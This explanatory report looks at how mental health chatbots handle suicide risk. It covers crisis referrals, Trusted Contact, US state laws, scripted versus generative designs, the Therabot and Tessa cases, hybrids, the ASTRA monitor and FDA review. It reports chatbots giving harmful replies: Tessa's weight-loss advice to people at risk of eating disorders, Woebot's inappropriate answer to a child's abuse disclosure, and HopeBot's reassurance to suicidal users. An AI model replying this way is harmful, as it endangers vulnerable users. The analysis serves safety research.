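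Human clinicians also miss many people in crisis. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel cites a somewhat dated National Academy of Sciences report that found about half of those who died by suicide were receiving mental health treatment at the time. Insel also says that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when clinicians ask.

Treatment can prevent suicides even if many of the people who die by suicide were in treatment. Suppose one person in 11 is in treatment, and that without it those people would be 20 times as likely as everyone else to die by suicide. If treatment halved their risk, they would still be ten times as likely to die, and would make up half of all the deaths. Deaths among people who confide in chatbots are hard to interpret for the same reason, because distress often leads them to the chatbot.

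Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, 29 of which were empirical studies of chatbots used for mental health support. Eighteen of those studies tested responses to written prompts or scenarios, and only two examined patients' conversations with chatbots. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet researched whether inappropriate replies harm users' mental health.

One study followed 3,843 adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This makes the link between heavy chatbot use and poor mental health weaker evidence that chatbots cause harm. It doesn't rule out harm to particular people, though, and a study of dependence can't show how a dangerous reply affects someone in crisis.

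### Does it help to bring in another person?

Most safeguards give the user a crisis line to contact. Insel writes that there is little evidence that this works. In the one study of uptake that he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, but the researchers did not verify how many did. He would prefer that chatbots connect people directly to care, for instance by transferring them to a crisis service, or alert someone when the risk is high.

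In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature called Trusted Contact. A user names a contact, who must agree to the role. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case. If they see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason but includes no transcript.

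The feature would have addressed the central problem in Rottenberg's case, which was that nobody around her knew. But it protects only people who set it up. Suppose 10% of users at risk have named a contact, the software detects 80% of their crises, and staff confirm 90% of those. A contact would then receive a message in about 7% of crises. Even perfect detection and review could not raise that above 10%, so adoption matters most. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures, according to MPR News.

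Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She noted that a user could switch to another account, and that someone whose chosen contact declined the role might feel worse. She would like companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation.

None of the tests, audits or reviews described here compares what happened to users when someone was alerted with what happened when nobody was. Withholding an alert from someone in immediate danger for an experiment would be wrong, but a company could randomly choose which users to invite to set up a contact to be alerted. It could then compare everyone it invited, whether or not they accepted, with everyone it did not invite.

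The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise be hospitalised after a suicide attempt during the study, and the invitation reduced that by a fifth, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few clinics could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has enough users. OpenAI would have to obtain users' consent and link the results to health records, which raises difficult questions about privacy.

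### What the law requires

Several US states have passed laws restricting the use of AI for mental health, and some now regulate companion chatbots. New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves, and the protocol must refer those users to a crisis service.

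New York also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person. California requires operators to publish their protocols and lets people injured by a violation sue. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so companies may dispute whether a general assistant qualifies. People can use one product both ways, as Rottenberg did when she used ChatGPT for recipes and as a therapist.

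Neither law requires the operator to alert another person. ChatGPT had already given Rottenberg the kind of referral both laws require, so it is unclear whether compliance would have changed what happened to her. The laws could still help users of products that previously offered no referral.

There is little public information about the effect of crisis referrals. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many they made. A high number could mean that a product detects danger well, that many of its users are in danger, or that it shows the referral notice too readily. Finding out whether the referrals help would require data on how many people contacted a crisis service and what happened to them afterwards.

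## Scripted chatbots compared with generative ones

The first scripted chatbot, ELIZA, imitated a therapist in 1966. With both scripted and generative chatbots, no person is replying to the user, so comparing them helps separate the harm that generated text adds from the harm of not talking to a person.

### One message in two systems

Suppose a user writes, "I just don't want to be here any more." They could mean the office, the town or being alive.

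A scripted chatbot first runs a classifier, trained on messages that people have labelled, to estimate what the user intends. It might assign a probability of 55% to trouble at work, 30% to low mood and 15% to suicidal thoughts. A rule then chooses a branch of the conversation, in the simplest case the one for the most likely intent. The program returns the text that a writer prepared for that branch, such as "Work can wear anyone down. Would you like to list what's bothering you?" If the user is suicidal, this reply doesn't address the danger.

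Developers can add a rule that opens a crisis branch whenever suicidal thoughts score above 10%. This user would then receive a helpline number, but so would many people who only hate their jobs.

Rules that look for particular words can miss indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. In a sample conversation with Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, a crisis classifier detected the danger in a sentence about having thoughts of "not wanting to be here". For *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn typed that sentence into several products. The companion service Character.AI, where specific words seemed to trigger the crisis notice, did not show it.

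A generative chatbot bases its reply on the whole conversation. If the user mentioned earlier that they had found a new home for their dog, the model can give more weight to the suicidal meaning of an ambiguous message and ask about suicide directly. But it might also reply "Sometimes walking away is the bravest thing you can do", which could help someone leave a bad job but could encourage a suicidal person to die.

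A clinician who spends a minute on each line can read a scripted chatbot's 5,000 lines in about two working weeks. Nobody can check all of a generative model's possible replies in advance, because even with just ten reasonable choices for each token, a model can write $10^{50}$ different replies of 50 tokens.

A clinician's review doesn't make a script safe, because the clinician approves each line without seeing every message it might answer. In 2018, the BBC tested the scripted chatbot Woebot by posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied with a line praising how much the child cared about connection.

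### Woebot's case for scripts

Woebot Health, which made the chatbot Woebot, argued that chatbots based mainly on rules suited healthcare better than generative ones. The company's writers wrote all of Woebot's lines, and its clinicians reviewed them. For clinical programs, the company also rated how closely the conversations followed established treatment. Classifiers guided users through something like a very large decision tree, modelled on how clinicians approach a problem.

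The company warned that language models invent facts and had called users bad people or declared love for them. It wanted any AI used in healthcare to have clinical improvement as its objective, rather than keeping people in conversation. Next-token prediction doesn't train a model for clinical improvement. A script has no training objective, but its writers can aim for clinical improvement directly and test whether they achieved it.

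Woebot Health had a commercial interest in this argument because it was defending its own product against a new technology. It is still right that a program that only returns stored text can't make up a diagnosis. The case for scripted chatbots is weaker when it comes to whether people will use them. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of people who downloaded a mental health app were still using it 15 days later.

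*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 users of generative chatbots. Several had also tried scripted apps and found them less satisfying, and one called them "frustratingly dumb". People who volunteer to discuss generative chatbots probably like them more than most users do, so this is weak evidence about users in general.

Woebot Health shut down its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether scripted chatbots work. But it shows that a company seeking approval for a cautious product can fail while millions of people take the same problems to general assistants that have no such approval.

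### Which kind helps more?

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies, nine of scripted chatbots and six of chatbots based on language models. It measured benefit with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the usual spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

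| Symptoms | Kind of chatbot | Studies | Effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Scripted | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression | Language model | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety | Scripted | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety | Language model | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

An effect of 0.27 means that the average user of a scripted chatbot did better than about 60% of the comparison group. It is the only one of the four results that is statistically significant, and it is barely so. The estimates for language models are larger, but so uncertain that they are compatible with anything from substantial harm to an implausibly large benefit.

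This doesn't show that scripts work better. When Du and colleagues compared them directly, language models did better by 0.095 standard deviations for depression and about 0.5 for anxiety, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the depression estimate is correct, a trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Thirteen of the 15 studies were randomised trials, and most had a low risk of bias, although one lost 72% of its participants. The studies also used different comparisons, which is a bigger problem. Three of the five anxiety studies of language models compared the chatbot with human care, while most scripted chatbots were compared with no treatment or self-help reading. Scripted chatbots did not do significantly better than the reading. Siddals and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found generative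 chatbots more effective at reducing distress, so reviewers don't agree on which kind helps more.

Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide. Their results concern the relief of ordinary symptoms, and a chatbot that relieves those could still fail someone in crisis.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, published in 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Hepburn reports that among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by about 51%, anxiety by 31% and eating disorders by 19%.

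Some of those people would have improved anyway. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, found that they improved more than the people on the waiting list, but that comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from generated text. A scripted chatbot offering the same exercises might have helped as much, and so might the attention and hope that come with any new treatment.

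The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Therabot's developers first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, which produced unsafe or ineffective replies. They then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The developers may have changed other things too, but their account suggests that the choice of training text mattered a great deal, even though a language model still generated the replies.

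During the trial, clinicians and researchers reviewed Therabot's replies and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. When the crisis classifier detected danger, the app displayed a flashing button that connected the user to emergency services or a crisis line, and a team member called or texted the user. Therabot kept responding in the meantime. Nicholas Jacobson, one of its developers, believes that ending the conversation could do serious harm.

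*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), notes that staff had to step in 13 times to correct replies such as inappropriate medical advice. Participants had already received the replies by then, so supervision limited the harm without preventing the errors. If those 13 corrections were the total for all 210 participants, the same rate among a million users would mean about 62,000 corrections.

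The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to the review. The trial's results are encouraging for a closely supervised chatbot used by people at lower risk, but they don't show what would happen if a company removed the staff and opened the app to everyone.

### Tessa and the cost of adding generation

Tessa was a scripted chatbot that researchers built to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk, it reduced their concerns about weight and shape. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) later offered Tessa to the public. In 2023, NEDA was preparing to close its human helpline.

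That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. NEDA took Tessa offline. According to NPR, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a question-answering feature that used generative AI. Cass said its contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have approved it.

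The advice resembles what many websites offer people who want to lose weight, so a model that has learned to predict such text could easily produce it. The advice is dangerous mainly because of who was asking. The original script had no branch for weight-loss advice because its writers knew who would use it.

The trial had tested the scripted Tessa, not the version that gave this advice. Once Cass changed how the chatbot produced its replies, the trial was no longer evidence that it was safe, although users saw the same name and the same charity behind it. With the helpline about to close, users would also have had fewer people to turn to when something went wrong.

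### Which combinations researchers have tested

Whether the replies are scripted or generated is separate from whether a person supervises them, which gives four combinations.

| | No supervising person | Supervising person |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted** | Small benefit for depression in eight studies | Trials of prescription programs, most of them not chatbots |
| **Generative** | Many tests of replies, few trials of users' health | Therabot's trial and a few smaller studies |

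The scripted studies tested chatbots without other treatment, though researchers may have monitored some of them. The nearest evidence on supervised scripted products comes from devices the FDA has authorised. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) counted fewer than 20 of these for mental health. None used AI, and most needed a prescription. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a wellness app company, lists a more recent device, Motivista, which treats some symptoms of schizophrenia alongside care from a clinician.

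The bottom left cell matters most for public safety, because it includes people who confide in ordinary assistants.

Therabot differs from a typical scripted app in both the source of its replies and the presence of staff supervision, so comparing the two can't separate these effects. A better trial would randomly assign people to scripted or generated replies, each with or without supervision. With 100 people in each of the four groups, researchers could compare 200 users of scripted text with 200 users of generated text, and use the same 400 people to measure the effect of supervision. They could also test whether supervision matters more when the replies are generated, but that would take more participants.

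### Putting generated text inside fixed rules

Developers can also combine scripted and generative methods. Olisaeloka and colleagues found several such hybrids in their review of 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots.

Clare uses rules to match a user's message to a prepared CBT exercise and a language model to supply the conversation around it. An assistant built by Vossen and colleagues normally uses ChatGPT, but if it detects a high-risk topic, it bypasses the model and returns fixed text with crisis lines. The chatbot TeaBot can decline to answer when its classifier is unsure.

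Woebot Health tested a more elaborate design before it closed its app. A classifier first screened the user's message for inappropriate requests. The system then searched a library of approved material, and a language model used that material to guide its reply. More classifiers checked the draft for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language before the user saw it.

Before the trial, the company tested this version with up to 42 invented users and found no violations. During the trial, researchers recorded four unwanted behaviours, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. The two results are compatible, since finding no failures among 42 users doesn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 7%.

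Fixed rules can't remove every risk, because a classifier still has to recognise which rule applies. If the classifier labels "I just don't want to be here any more" as a complaint about work, the assistant built by Vossen and colleagues passes the message to ChatGPT. In that case, this hybrid is safer than a script if ChatGPT recognises the danger, as Ash did in most of the cases its classifier missed. But if the classifier and the model tend to miss the same subtle messages, using both helps less than their separate success rates suggest.

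Switching to fixed text can also hurt the user. Most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed said safety messages had disrupted conversations they valued. One 18-year-old felt rejected and compared the experience to losing the last chance to talk to someone. Therabot's developers tried to avoid this by leaving the crisis button beside the conversation while the model wrote its own response.

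Most of the 21 studies described less protection than these examples. Twelve trained a model further on selected text and nine relied on written instructions, often in combination. Seven described human oversight, ranging from a therapist controlling the session to occasional contact with researchers. Several had no detailed plan for a crisis beyond telling users to seek help elsewhere. HopeBot, which relied on instructions, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

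Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that layered systems outperformed simpler ones. That is plausible, but no study in the review defined what counted as an adverse event, and only two, of generative Woebot and Therabot, formally monitored such events. Those two found problems partly because staff looked for them, so other chatbots may have no recorded failures because nobody checked.

### Automated monitoring

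Having clinicians read every reply, as Therabot's team did, would be very expensive for a large service. A second AI could instead read the conversations and alert staff. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, ASTRA, in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*. ASTRA gives a language model a whole conversation and a list of eight problems to look for.

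Clinicians wrote 100 conversations, some with obvious dangers and some with subtle ones, and people labeled the problems in each. ASTRA detected every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms for that problem. But it detected only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to self-harm, apparently missing 6 of 23.

This gap is serious because a monitor that flags a suicidal user but not a dangerous reply may lead staff to think the chatbot is handling the situation well. It may also be hard to close, since judging a reply takes more than spotting a worrying phrase. When the researchers revised ASTRA's instructions to include potential harm to children, its detection of rude or otherwise inappropriate replies fell from 79% to 55%. They tested the second version on different conversations, and each group contained few such replies,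 so chance may explain the drop.

ASTRA raised no false alarms in the test, but there were so few conversations that the true rate could be as high as about 5%, enough to overwhelm the staff of a large service. The test also used complete conversations, so it shows that ASTRA could help staff follow up with users, but not that it could stop a bad reply in time.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

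On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a doctor could prescribe to an adult with depression who had refused ordinary therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw possible benefits, especially for people in rural areas and other places with few services. They also worried that the chatbot might invent information, treat some groups unfairly, miss cues that a therapist would notice, or become less accurate over time.

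Many of the safeguards discussed involve other people. A clinician would examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and the clinician and patient would agree on what to do if things got worse. The app could include a one-tap button for emergency help. It should also make clear that the user isn't talking to a human therapist.

The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, and members wanted stronger evidence than that. For a chatbot that works without a clinician, they suggested trials to show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. Such trials would compare the two generative cells of the table, which no trial in these reviews appears to have done.

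The committee became more worried when the FDA asked about use without a clinician or by younger patients. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, members hesitated to recommend the chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, and had concerns about selling one without a prescription. When the FDA asked about prescribing it to depressed children, the panel was silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, according to Law360.

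Outside speakers disagreed about where regulation should begin. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that existing rules dealt with the main risks of wellness products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that wellness products aren't a distinct category, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Hull has a commercial interest, but Zuckerman's objection is strong regardless, because the FDA's rules depend largely on what a company intends its product to do, while the danger depends on the problems its users have.

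One committee member asked how regulators could stop companies from using too few staff to meet a human oversight requirement. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step into its chatbot's conversations, answered that rules should tie the number of professionals to the number of users and hold those professionals accountable.

The FDA has moved slowly since then. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) chose the first manufacturer for a pilot programme called TEMPO. According to Moen, the programme covers devices for depression and anxiety only when a clinician supervises treatment. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that, under the paper's approach, risk would depend on what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and on what could happen if someone relied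 on its output.

The paper also discusses testing these products somewhat as medical schools test trainees. RAPS reports that under this approach the FDA would evaluate the finished product that patients use, not just the underlying model. This would suit hybrids, whose safety depends on their rules and filters as well as the model. If the FDA had regulated Tessa as a device and applied the test to updates, someone would also have had to test Tessa again after Cass changed it.

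None of this is binding yet, as the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is, by its own description, neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. As of November 2026, the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's auditing office.
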